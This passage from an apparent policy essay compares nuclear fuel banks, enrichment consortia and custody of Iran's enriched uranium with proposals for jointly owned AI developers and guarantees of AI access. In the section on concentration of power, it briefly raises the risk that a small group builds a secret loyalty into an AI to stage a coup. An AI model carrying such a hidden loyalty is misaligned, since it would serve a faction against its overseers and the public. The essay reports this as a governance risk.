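The members could get closer to the 1946 plan by also reserving some equipment for the consortium. Everyone else could be required to split their chips into small groups with slow links between them, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, and a fast cable between two groups would itself be a violation. In the invented example with 1,000 sites, an equally clear sign raised the share of alarms that were real from 4% to 90%. Companies that train large but harmless models would need an exemption, and each exemption would make the sign less clear.

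Hausenloy and colleagues rely mainly on a compute threshold. They expect that no extra monitoring would be needed at home, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. But a government that wanted to cheat could use its own chips or tell a cloud company to keep quiet, so the signatories would also have to check each other.

The level of the threshold determines how much searching is left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ operations in 2023, while Forethought's draft treaty has 10²⁷. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, a 100-day run at the lower threshold needs

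10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290 chips

and one at the higher threshold needs about 290,000. It would be hard to hide 290,000 chips, but 290 would fit in a large room. The higher threshold is therefore much easier to enforce, although it leaves more AI development outside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower theirs further as training methods improve, so the search would get harder still.

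A monopoly can also make cheating more rewarding. When everyone else has stopped, a state that secretly trains a strong model competes only with the consortium. Sharing the consortium's products reduces the gain from cheating, but only for members who trust that the sharing will continue.

### What colleagues would see

Inspectors at a data centre can count chips, check cables and measure power. A foreign engineer working there would also know what a training run is for, what data it uses and which experiments have failed. Belfield notes that partners in a joint project would have to tell each other when a run will start, how long it will last and how much compute it will use. A purely national project could hide this more easily.

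Colleagues would also know the best current training methods, so they would know how few chips a hidden run would need. An inspector might be applying a treaty threshold that is years out of date. Colleagues would also probably notice before any inspector did if several of the host's best engineers suddenly left for jobs they could not discuss. Such departures would be useful evidence of a parallel programme, though they would not show where it was.

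Strict security would take away much of this benefit. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", so that no one could steal everything. Each scientist would therefore see less of the others' work. A partner would need its own people in every compartment to be confident that nobody had diverted the chips to an undeclared run.

In Belfield's partnership, the foreign colleagues would all come from American allies. Belfield argues that China would still gain some reassurance, because it is hard to persuade several governments to take part in a surprise attack, and because the project could send Beijing edited versions of its risk assessments. But Chinese officials would have to trust governments that share intelligence with Washington. Chinese staff would be best placed to reassure China, but this design excludes them.

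### Sharing the technology or leaving it with one partner

Urenco shared sensitive technology among its partners, while Eurodif left it with France. The same choice affects all five risks at an AI developer.

| Risk | All partners share the technology | One partner holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Mixed teams may notice an undeclared run on shared chips | Partners depend on what the holder reports |
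| Theft of weights | More people and governments have access | Fewer people have access |
| Spread of know-how | Any partner's staff can take methods home | Methods stay with the holder unless someone steals them |
| Parallel programme | Partners know how to train a model and need only chips | Partners lack the methods, but the holder can run a secret project unseen |
| Breakout | Partners could rebuild elsewhere if they have chips | Partners have little to rebuild from |

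MAGIC's staff would sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty, and promise not to work on similar projects after leaving. The promise might stop a scientist from joining a company, but it would do little if a government called its own scientists home to work on a secret programme, since that same government would have to enforce it.

Staff who took a better training method home could save a parallel programme a great many chips, and a smaller training run is easier to hide. Safety research could also produce such methods. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to look for ways to get the same ability from smaller and less opaque models, and they warn that anyone who applied these methods to the largest models could make them far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

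Keeping the technology in one country does not make it safe from spies. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the wartime bomb project, but that several Americans also passed on its secrets.

The IAEA group concluded that Urenco's approach suits partners who have already developed the technology. By that reasoning, the United States and China, which both already train advanced models, would risk less by working side by side than the United States would by teaching countries that cannot train them. Current proposals nonetheless exclude China or limit its role. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because of espionage, and Forethought would invite China only as a non-founding member, on the assumption that Washington would accept nothing more. A project without China might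 work well, but the United States and China would still need another way to verify each other's conduct.

### If the host takes over

The 1946 consultants wanted to spread plants across several countries so that any one host could seize only its own share. Forethought would likewise put half of the chips outside the United States. But a data centre normally needs all of a model's weights to run it, so the American government could still seize the whole model along with the chips on its territory.

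Forethought would therefore encrypt the weights, divide them among the founding members, and allow decryption only if two thirds of them agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Bostrom suggests a version less open to abuse by a single partner, in which the data centres keep running as long as enough countries send them signed messages.

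These devices matter because punishment might come too late. The Netherlands could stop selling chipmaking machines to the United States, but this would take a long time to hurt a country with working data centres. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which progress is very fast and the first project to build AGI determines what happens next, so others get a share of power only if the project chooses to give them one. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, but a host that believed it would have no reason to fear what its partners might do a year later.

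France already had nuclear weapons when it hosted Eurodif, but an American host would not yet have AGI and so would have much more to gain from seizing the jointly owned developer.

In Belfield's partnership, the United States would make the decisions and have the clusters on its own soil, so it would not need to seize anything. Dissatisfied allies could complain or leave. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American bomb project, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

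A host can also take control through ordinary laws. The American government might promise never to nationalise Bostrom's proposed company, yet forbid it to export its best models. Like Iran at Eurodif, foreign shareholders would then own part of a business whose best products they could not get. Bostrom hopes that influential American shareholders would oppose outright confiscation. But he concedes that AI companies may be easier targets than arms manufacturers, because they create few jobs and the public may blame them for destroying many.

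A small neutral host would be less able to exploit what it seized, but also less able to defend the site against a larger country. It might also lack the power supply. Belfield estimates that the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, which is most of the electricity used in Singapore, for example.

### Concentration of power

A joint project could be dangerous even if it doesn't break down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competing developers have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and that competition makes them sell their best systems widely. A single project could keep its strongest models for itself and would probably work very closely with the American government. A small group would also find it easier to build a secret loyalty to themselves into the AI without being caught,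 which could help them stage a coup.

Belfield replies that power is already concentrated, since only four or five of the largest technology companies and their partners can afford frontier training. Forethought's 2026 proposal relies on each government to insist on checks before joining, out of fear that the others would dominate it. Bostrom adds that a purely American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership, whereas anyone with enough money could buy shares in the company he proposes.

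The 2024 note considers checks and balances, and suggests that many companies could adapt a single project's models and compete to sell them. But Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it had enormous power, and its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good. The 2026 proposal nevertheless tentatively favours an international project. The objection seems weaker against a real coalition than against a single government, but a coalition offers no protection if one member can outvote the rest, which the draft treaty might allow.

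Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, lists checks that the United States could adopt without partners. These include a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse new training runs, and a way for ordinary staff to trigger an emergency pause. Congress would have to give the board this power and could take it away. Foreign co-owners could add a veto that no single legislature can repeal, provided they hold something the project needs, such as part of a decryption key.

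### Delay, and the race outside

International projects are often slow. The F-35 programme, Belfield's own example, is known for running late and over budget. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a single laboratory might produce less safety research than several independent ones. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure.

Part of the purpose of a jointly owned developer is to go slowly, since a developer without close rivals can pause when its models become dangerous. A pause is useful only if outsiders do not catch up during it. In a 2024 note, Forethought expected that merging the Western projects would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal the model weights. The 2026 design would create a lead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts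 that AGI would then arrive sooner, in exchange for more control over it. A government outside the project would have trouble distinguishing this plan from an attempt to win the race.

### Why a leader would share

A country that is well ahead may see no reason to accept partners. Forethought's main counterexample is Intelsat, which the United States had the technology and money to build alone but chose to share. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and accept ground stations. A trained model doesn't require ground stations abroad, so Intelsat is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears.

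American developers depend on allies for chips and the machines that make them, and Forethought imagines these allies threatening to withhold supplies or sell them to China. Belfield thinks the allies have some leverage but doubts they could act without the United States, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on it for their defence.

The timing of the bargain could also weaken the partners' position. Intelsat's other members accepted American dominance in 1964 because they expected, correctly, that the American lead would shrink before the promised renegotiation. Forethought's treaty also starts with interim terms, and the permanent ones could be delayed until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. The host's lead might be greater than ever by then, so partners would be safer if they secured their votes, keys and chips at the start.

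### What governments have done

European leaders have come closest to adopting such a proposal, though they remain far from it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI. In 2025 the Commission announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE, in its AI Continent Action Plan. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published *Building CERN for AI*, says that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of its proposed institution. But Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the pan-European research centre that is needed. RAISE is a science programme and would not restrict anyone's training runs.

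American plans have been national or private. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a joint venture to invest $100 billion in American data centres, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. Its owners are companies with a commercial interest in building faster, and they do not include a rival government. The official dialogue between the United States and China has produced no plan to develop AI together.

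## Fuel banks, and access to AI in return for restraint

Most countries with nuclear power stations have little use for a share in an enrichment plant if they can reliably buy fuel. A fuel bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which suits power stations but not bombs, for countries whose usual suppliers have cut them off. Its main purpose is to remove an honest reason for building an enrichment plant. Some AI proposals would similarly guarantee other countries access to advanced models or chips, so that fewer of them would want to train frontier models themselves.

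### What assured fuel reveals about motives

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, has applied the argument to Iran. If Iran could count on buying fuel, it should in principle not need a large enrichment programme. If it enriched anyway, other governments would have more reason to suspect that it wanted a bomb.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that outsiders think a country is equally likely to want weapons or only electricity. A country that wants weapons builds an enrichment plant 90% of the time. One that wants only electricity builds a plant 50% of the time if its fuel supply is uncertain, and 10% of the time if the supply is assured. When outsiders see a plant, the chance that the country wants weapons is

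0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64% without assured fuel

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% with assured fuel

The inspectors have seen the same plant in both cases, but it is much stronger evidence in the second.

The 10% assumption is the weak point. The Hoover Institution notes that countries also enrich to keep up with their neighbours technologically or to gain security benefits, and a fuel bank addresses neither motive. If 40% of honest countries would still build a plant, the second figure drops to 69%, hardly better than with no bank.

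### The bank in Kazakhstan

In 2006 NTI offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for an international fuel bank, on the condition that governments added $100 million and the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors approved a plan. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway pledged the rest. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that the Board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Kazakhstan was the only country that had offered to host it.

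Setting up the bank took another nine years. The IAEA had to negotiate a legal agreement with Kazakhstan, build a store and arrange transit through Russia and China. In late 2019 the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Jawerth writes in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that this is enough for one full core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three of the partial reloads that keep one running. The $150 million should cover the bank's costs until 2036. The IAEA owns the uranium, and the plant's operator is responsible for its safety and security.

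The IAEA will sell uranium to a member country only if it meets five conditions:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power station.
2. The country cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
3. The IAEA's latest safeguards report concludes that the country has not diverted any declared nuclear material.
4. The Board of Governors is not considering any problem with safeguards in the country.
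5. The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which will also cover the uranium from the bank.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor. The buyer also needs the IAEA's permission to enrich the uranium further, which matters because making ordinary reactor fuel already takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

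Three of the five conditions depend on inspectors, so the bank cannot replace inspections. Iran, which stopped inspections at its bombed nuclear sites in 2025, would presumably not qualify. Governments on the Board could also use the fourth condition to block a sale for political reasons, by keeping a safeguards question open.

The bank has practical limits too. It stores uranium as a chemical compound that a manufacturer must still turn into fuel rods, so it would not help a country whose dispute is with the manufacturer. It also holds only enough for one reactor core, which is very little for a country with many reactors. An American official told Horner that the bank was for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out".

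### Russia's reserve and the virtual banks

Russia opened a larger reserve in February 2011 at Angarsk in Siberia, where it also runs an enrichment centre with foreign shareholders. Yudin (2010), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, explains how a sale would work. The IAEA's director general asks for the uranium, Russia delivers it with the export licences, and the IAEA briefly owns it before passing it to the buyer.

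In a virtual bank, suppliers or their governments promise to provide fuel when a customer needs it, but no fuel is stored. The best-developed scheme is British, and its terms are in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). A supplier government signs an agreement with the customer's government and the IAEA, promising not to interrupt an existing contract by revoking the export licence. Strictly speaking, this backs up the market, and the British text reserves the term "virtual reserve" for governments' promises to make uranium available to the IAEA itself.

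| | IAEA bank | Angarsk reserve | British scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes, about one core | 120 tonnes, about two cores | None |
| Owner before a sale | IAEA | Russia | The supplier |
| Funding | About $150 million from donors | Russia pays; stock worth about $250 million | Little or no cost |
| Reason for use | Exceptional disruption, with no other source | Disruption that is neither technical nor commercial | Covers a contract from the start |
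| Board vote | 28 for, 0 against, 6 abstaining (2010) | 23 for, 8 against, 3 abstaining (2009) | 26 for, 0 against, 8 abstaining (2011) |

A country that has fallen out with Russia would have little reason to rely on the fuel bank at Angarsk. Ukraine joined the enrichment centre there, and Russia later invaded Ukraine. The IAEA bank is less exposed to such disputes because no single supplier owns its stock. However, its transit agreements are with Russia and China, and either could make a delivery difficult.

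The British promise has a large exception. A supplier may still revoke a licence if its international obligations or its own published export standards require it, and a government can rewrite those standards. The agreement also lasts no more than three years, while a power station runs for decades. But the scheme costs almost nothing, and it might stop a government from cutting off a customer over a brief dispute.

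### A bank that nobody has used

No country appears to have drawn on the IAEA bank. The plant's operator has said that nobody had requested uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025), the plant's account of an IAEA inspection in September 2025, mentions no withdrawals. There is no sign that anyone has used the Angarsk reserve either. When it opened, Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, found it hard to imagine a country needing it, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*.

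This doesn't prove that the banks have failed. The IAEA's staff described theirs as "designed to be used rarely", and a supplier may be less inclined to cut off a customer that could turn to a bank. If the reassurance works, countries forgo enrichment and keep buying on the market, but they would do the same if the bank made no difference to them.

A country that dropped plans to enrich because of the bank would be better evidence, but it is hard to find one. The Emirates gave money to the bank, but they promised not to enrich a decade before it had any uranium. A simpler explanation for the lack of customers is that countries can already buy fuel on the market. The IAEA expert group of 2005 mentions a Finnish power station that in two years bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a 2017 paper, calls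 fuel assurances largely a solution to a problem that most countries do not face. The bank is probably irrelevant to those countries, but it may still be worthwhile insurance for a newcomer with one reactor and one supplier.

### Why countries would not give up enrichment

The early proposals offered guaranteed fuel in return for restraint. In February 2004 President George W. Bush suggested that exporters guarantee fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. He also wanted exporters to refuse equipment for either process to any country that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. The 2005 experts likewise expected that countries with a guaranteed supply would agree not to build their own plants.

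Many countries that buy fuel objected. As Yudin explains, the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises them an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and they had already accepted that only five countries may have nuclear weapons. They feared the proposals would add a second inequality and leave them dependent on a cartel of suppliers. In June 2009 several of them blocked two fuel bank plans at the IAEA's Board. ElBaradei, the agency's director general, concluded that no plan that "smacks of inequality or dependency" would succeed.

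Supporters of the banks therefore dropped the condition. The rules of the IAEA bank state that a buyer keeps its right to enrich uranium, so a country can buy from the bank and enrich as well. Ta (2012) attended several seminars on fuel banks and found that most people there still sincerely believed that users would have to renounce enrichment. Dropping the condition made the bank acceptable, but the donors received no promise of restraint in return.

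A promise of fuel would not have stopped a country that wanted a bomb. In the compliance condition, assured fuel reduces G, the gain from cheating, only by the part that came from electricity. If 7 of the 10 in the earlier example came from a secure fuel supply, a fuel bank cuts G to 3, which could make compliance the better choice. If the whole gain came from the prospect of a weapon, G stays at 10.

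In February 2026, the American envoy Steve Witkoff tested Iran's motives by offering free fuel for its research reactors, and Iran refused. By Witkoff's account, the Iranians called the offer an assault on their dignity. He concluded that all they wanted was to enrich uranium.

Kelsey Davenport disputes this inference in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026). Iran has long treated enrichment as a sovereign right, and it had good reason to doubt an American promise. President Trump had abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement while Iran was complying with it, and in June 2025 he joined Israel's attack on Iran during negotiations. Supplying American fuel would also have required an agreement that Congress could block.

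Davenport is right that the refusal proved little. Suppose a government that wanted weapons would refuse such an offer 90% of the time, and an honest one in Iran's position would refuse 80% of the time. If we thought there was a 50% chance that Iran wanted weapons, its refusal should raise that only to 53%. An offer of fuel is a good test only if an honest government would believe it. The United States and Israel attacked two days after the talks, although Davenport thinks Trump had probably already decided to go to war.

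### Offers of access to AI

Forethought's draft treaty, modelled on Intelsat, comes closest to Bush's trade. Countries outside the project could use its models if they stopped frontier training. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a looser bargain. The United States and its allies would offer members benefits such as subsidised access to frontier models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, and cash. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and help keep dangerous systems from outsiders. They could keep training models under common safety standards, but a country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of advanced chips and software.

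Other proposals don't require a promise of restraint. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends giving other countries access to useful AI applications to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own. Fuel banks are similarly meant to reduce a country's motive to produce its own nuclear fuel, but CNAS also aims to make the United States the preferred supplier.

The US government briefly had a similar policy. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 let most countries import chips for ordinary purposes but restricted very large clusters (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies were almost exempt, and China and Russia remained barred. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. A country deciding whether to rely on American access would have seen the terms change within four months.

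An access guarantee would have to specify how much computing it covers, because a model is of little use without chips to run it. The Institute for Law & AI has published a proposal for a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would give each country its own version of the same model and roughly half the computing for running them. A fixed quantity would also go out of date, because a ten-year-old AI chip is close to worthless, while uranium stored for ten years is as useful as when it arrived. A promise of access to last year's model is also close to worthless if rivals have this year's.

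Many of the countries likely to accept such an offer could not train a frontier model anyway. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a survey that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. The other countries would give up little by promising restraint, and their promises wouldn't make anyone much safer. Countries that can train frontier models would give up far more, and so would AI developers, because models are their main product. Electricity companies, by contrast, have no wish to enrich uranium.

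The access guarantee would also need something like the IAEA's conditions for releasing fuel. Before supplying a country, the provider would want to know that the country had no undeclared training runs. No agency can currently certify that, and O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody knows whether governments could check compliance at an acceptable cost. The guarantee might make weak monitoring good enough by reducing the gain from cheating, but some monitoring would have to exist first.

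### Learning from the answers

A reactor uses up its fuel, but an AI model's answers remain after the customer has read them, and another developer can use them as training data. Through this process, called distillation, access to AI can help a country build the kind of model it was supposed to do without.

American developers such as OpenAI have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Their complaint is that DeepSeek used their models' answers without permission.

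OpenAI and Anthropic sell access on terms that restrict customers from using the answers to build competing models, which is a weaker, small-scale form of the bargain of access for restraint. If OpenAI is right about DeepSeek, its contract terms and monitoring did not prevent a violation. The dispute is not a direct test of a treaty, because DeepSeek had not promised to forgo frontier training.

A national guarantee would make distillation harder to notice. Suppose a country's residents send a model 100 million questions a day, and a secret programme needs 10 million answers. If the programme spreads its questions over 100 days, they make up 0.1% of the traffic. The provider could look for suspicious patterns, but it would have to examine questions from the whole country, including its civil servants and companies. Limits on use would reduce how much could be distilled, but also make the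 guarantee less valuable.

Fuel suppliers have a remedy that AI providers lack. Under the British scheme, a supplier can demand the return of its uranium after a violation, along with any plutonium a reactor has made from it. An AI provider that demanded the return of its model's answers could not be sure that the customer had kept no copies, and a model already trained on those answers would keep what it had learned.

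### Losing access overnight

A power station can normally run for a year or more on the fuel in its core, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier. A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer in seconds. If a country's hospitals and tax offices depend on the model, a cutoff would make L in the compliance condition, the loss from being caught, large and immediate. The risk of a cutoff also gives an honest government a reason to want its own model, much as Iran cites its undelivered Eurodif uranium as a reason to enrich.

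A variety of suppliers protects buyers in the nuclear fuel market. The leading American AI companies compete with each other but are all subject to the same export laws. A promise by Google to supply any customer that OpenAI cut off would not help if the US government had ordered both companies to stop.

Belfield describes two ways for partner countries to get access. Users could send questions to a model hosted by the project, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation to run in the partner country. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* suggests that foreign customers rent chips in American data centres. These arrangements differ in how much power they leave with the provider.

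| Form of access | How fast the provider can end it | What the customer could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to a hosted model | At once | Saved answers |
| Rented chips in the provider's country | At once | Whatever it had already copied out |
| Licensed copy run in the customer's country | Slowly, by withholding updates and chips | The model and the chips |

O'Keefe wants shared benefits to be valuable to recipients without letting them leave the agreement and keep the assets. These aims conflict because a copy of a model that the provider can't withdraw is useful both to a government that keeps the agreement and to one that breaks it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explore resolving this conflict with chips that have an added processor to enforce agreed rules. A provider could share a model on such chips and give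 up the power to withdraw it, while the chips blocked forbidden uses. But Aarne and Petrie note that a customer who broke into a single device might be able to extract the model.

### Other sources of supply

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already give many countries a supply of AI that no provider can cut off. DeepSeek released a strong one in January 2025 despite American export controls. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models would push users into informal channels, make countries more dependent on foreign cloud services, and send demand to providers outside Western regulation. For a government that wants AI for schools or public services, such a model may be a better guarantee of access than any treaty. It also removes a legitimate reason to train a frontier model, even without an agreement to trade restraint for access.

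A guarantee of access to American AI is a weaker incentive if a country can get good Chinese models anyway. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. For such a country, the American offer would provide roughly a seven-month lead. That could matter a great deal for defence against cyberattacks, but a school could easily wait seven months for a comparable Chinese model.

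Chips are a stronger bargaining tool, because countries cannot download them. O'Keefe's agreement depends on the United States and its allies being able to deny chips to countries that break the rules, and he warned in 2024 that China was trying to build an independent chip industry. Chinese developers already run some of their models on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei still makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so it could not soon replace American supplies for many countries. If its output grows, a country expelled from an American-led agreement will be able to buy from Huawei instead, and will lose only the advantage of Nvidia's chips over Huawei's.

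## Uranium and warheads in another party's custody

Fuel banks and access guarantees give a country a reason not to make something dangerous. Custody, meaning physical possession of an asset by someone who may not own it, applies to dangerous things that already exist. Since 2009 negotiators have tried several times to move Iran's enriched uranium abroad, and succeeded once. Since the 1950s the United States has kept nuclear warheads in Europe beside the allied aircraft and missiles that would carry them. In both cases the owner risks losing the asset, because the country holding the uranium may not return it and an ally could take the warheads stored on its base.

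### The swap that Iran refused

In 2009 Iran was running short of fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that made medical isotopes. The reactor needed uranium enriched to almost 20%, and Iran had enriched uranium only to 3.5%. The United States, Russia, France and the IAEA proposed a swap in which Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium to Russia for further enrichment, and France would turn the product into fuel for the reactor. That amount was about three quarters of Iran's stock and roughly enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further.

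Iranian negotiators accepted the idea in October 2009, but politicians at home attacked it. The fuel would take about a year to make, and in the meantime Iran would have neither the uranium nor the fuel. Iranian officials, who already cited Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers were unreliable, asked for a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil. That would have kept the uranium in Iran during the year when the other governments most wanted it out. The talks stalled, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20% itself.

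Brazil and Turkey revived the plan that May as an escrow. Iran would deposit the 1,200 kilograms in Turkey, where it would remain Iranian property, and Turkey would return it on request if the other side broke the agreement. This met Iran's main objection. But Iran's stock had grown by about half since the autumn, to roughly 2,400 kilograms, so the same shipment would have left about a bomb's worth behind, and Iran intended to continue enriching to 20%. The United States rejected the plan, and the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions in June. Under the escrow, Iran could take back its uranium if the fuel never came, but the other governments had no remedy if Iran kept enriching.

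### What the 2015 shipment achieved

On 28 December 2015 a ship left Iran for Russia with more than 25,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of enriched uranium, as the nuclear agreement of that July required. The cargo included material enriched to 5% and 20%, scrap and unfinished fuel plates, and a US spokesman thought the shipment contained almost all of Iran's stock, according to *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal*.

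The shipment avoided the dispute of 2009 because it was an exchange. Sanger and Kramer (2015) report in *Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia* that Iran received natural uranium in return, some of it from Kazakhstan. Iran did not have to wait for anyone to make fuel, and because the transfer was permanent, the parties needed no rule for returning the enriched uranium.

The time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb is roughly

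time = enrichment work still to do / work the plant can do per year

Removing enriched uranium increases the enrichment work still needed to make a bomb, and removing centrifuges reduces the work the plant can do in a year. The table uses the separative work formula from the discussion of Urenco and assumes that each bomb needs 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. It also assumes a hypothetical plant that can do 10,000 units of separative work a year, or 5,000 after some centrifuges are removed. The table leaves out the time needed to rearrange the plant and build the weapon.

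| Starting material | Work left for one bomb | Full plant | Half the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 units | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Enriched to 3.5% | 2,000 units | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 530 units | 19 days | 39 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 140 units | 5 days | 10 days |

Shipping out the 3.5% material moves the country up one row, from 2.4 months to 6.5. Halving the plant as well raises the time to 13 months. Official American estimates were similar. US Secretary of State John Kerry said the shipment alone more than tripled the previous time of two to three months, according to WUNC's *Iran Ships Over 25K Pounds Of Uranium To Russia* (2015). The rest of the increase, to at least a year, depended on other parts of the agreement, including a sharp cut in the number of centrifuges, which Christian Science Monitor's *Russia removes Iran's enriched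 uranium as per nuke deal* describes.

If the full plant kept running without limits, it could replace a bomb's worth of 3.5% uranium in about four months, and the country would be back in the second row. The natural uranium that Iran received in exchange could serve as feed. The agreement therefore limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Iran had to dilute any remaining excess to the level of natural uranium or below, as the American official in charge of implementation told Congress in USIP's *Ambassador Mull on Iran Deal Status*. Inspectors had to check all of this for as long as the limits lasted.

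The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. Russia had taken away Iran's earlier stock of enriched uranium, but it had no control over the centrifuges Iran used to make more.

### A stock that nobody can count

When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the same formula, one bomb takes about 42 kilograms of this, so Iran had enough for ten. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has given the same figure.

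Inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since the bombing, although IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also worried that others might misuse information about its programme. The United States had offered rewards of up to $20 million for such information. This is the transparency–security trade-off again, since an attacker could use a report of the uranium's location to target it.

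Without inspections, even a willing Iran would have trouble proving it had handed everything over. Suppose it delivered 400 of its 441 kilograms to Russia and said the bombing had destroyed the rest. The missing 41 kilograms would be almost exactly one bomb's worth. Russia could weigh what arrived, but only inspectors at the bombed sites could find out what happened to the rest.

The uncertain state of Iran's centrifuges makes its stock of enriched uranium more important. If Iran had only a small working plant that could do 500 units of enrichment work a year, it would need almost 11 years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, but just over three months from uranium already enriched to 60%. Removing the stock would therefore achieve most if the bombing left Iran with little capacity to enrich.

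On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material.

Negotiators have considered both diluting Iran's enriched uranium and removing it from the country. In June 2026 US officials read journalists a draft memorandum that called for Iran, at minimum, to dilute the material (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The two governments left the mechanism for handling the stock to later talks (AFP, *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal*, 2026). By the end of October a reported draft included a possible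 transfer to a third country, according to i24NEWS.

Russia has long offered to take Iran's enriched uranium. Its foreign ministry said on 11 November that the offer still stood and that the decision was entirely Tehran's, according to Sputnik's *俄外交部：俄罗斯提出将浓缩铀从伊朗运出的建议依然有效* (2026). On the same day, RFE/RL quoted Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, as saying that Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" and had told Moscow this.

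Diluting the uranium would remove the need for a foreign custodian. Mixing the whole stock with natural uranium to bring it down to 3.5% enrichment would produce about nine tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel and raise the enrichment work still needed for one bomb from 140 units to 2,000. Iran would keep the fuel and would not have to trust anyone to return it. But inspectors would have to watch the mixing, and a large enough plant could enrich the uranium again.

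A foreign custodian would have to satisfy two governments with opposite fears. If Russia held the uranium on deposit, Iran would worry that Russia might keep it as part of a deal with the United States, and the United States would worry that Russia might return it after the two fell out. If Russia bought the uranium outright, as in 2015, Iran would no longer have to worry about getting it back, but it would permanently give up a bargaining chip. Neither arrangement would stop new production, which a regional enrichment consortium was supposed to address.

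### Plutonium on deposit

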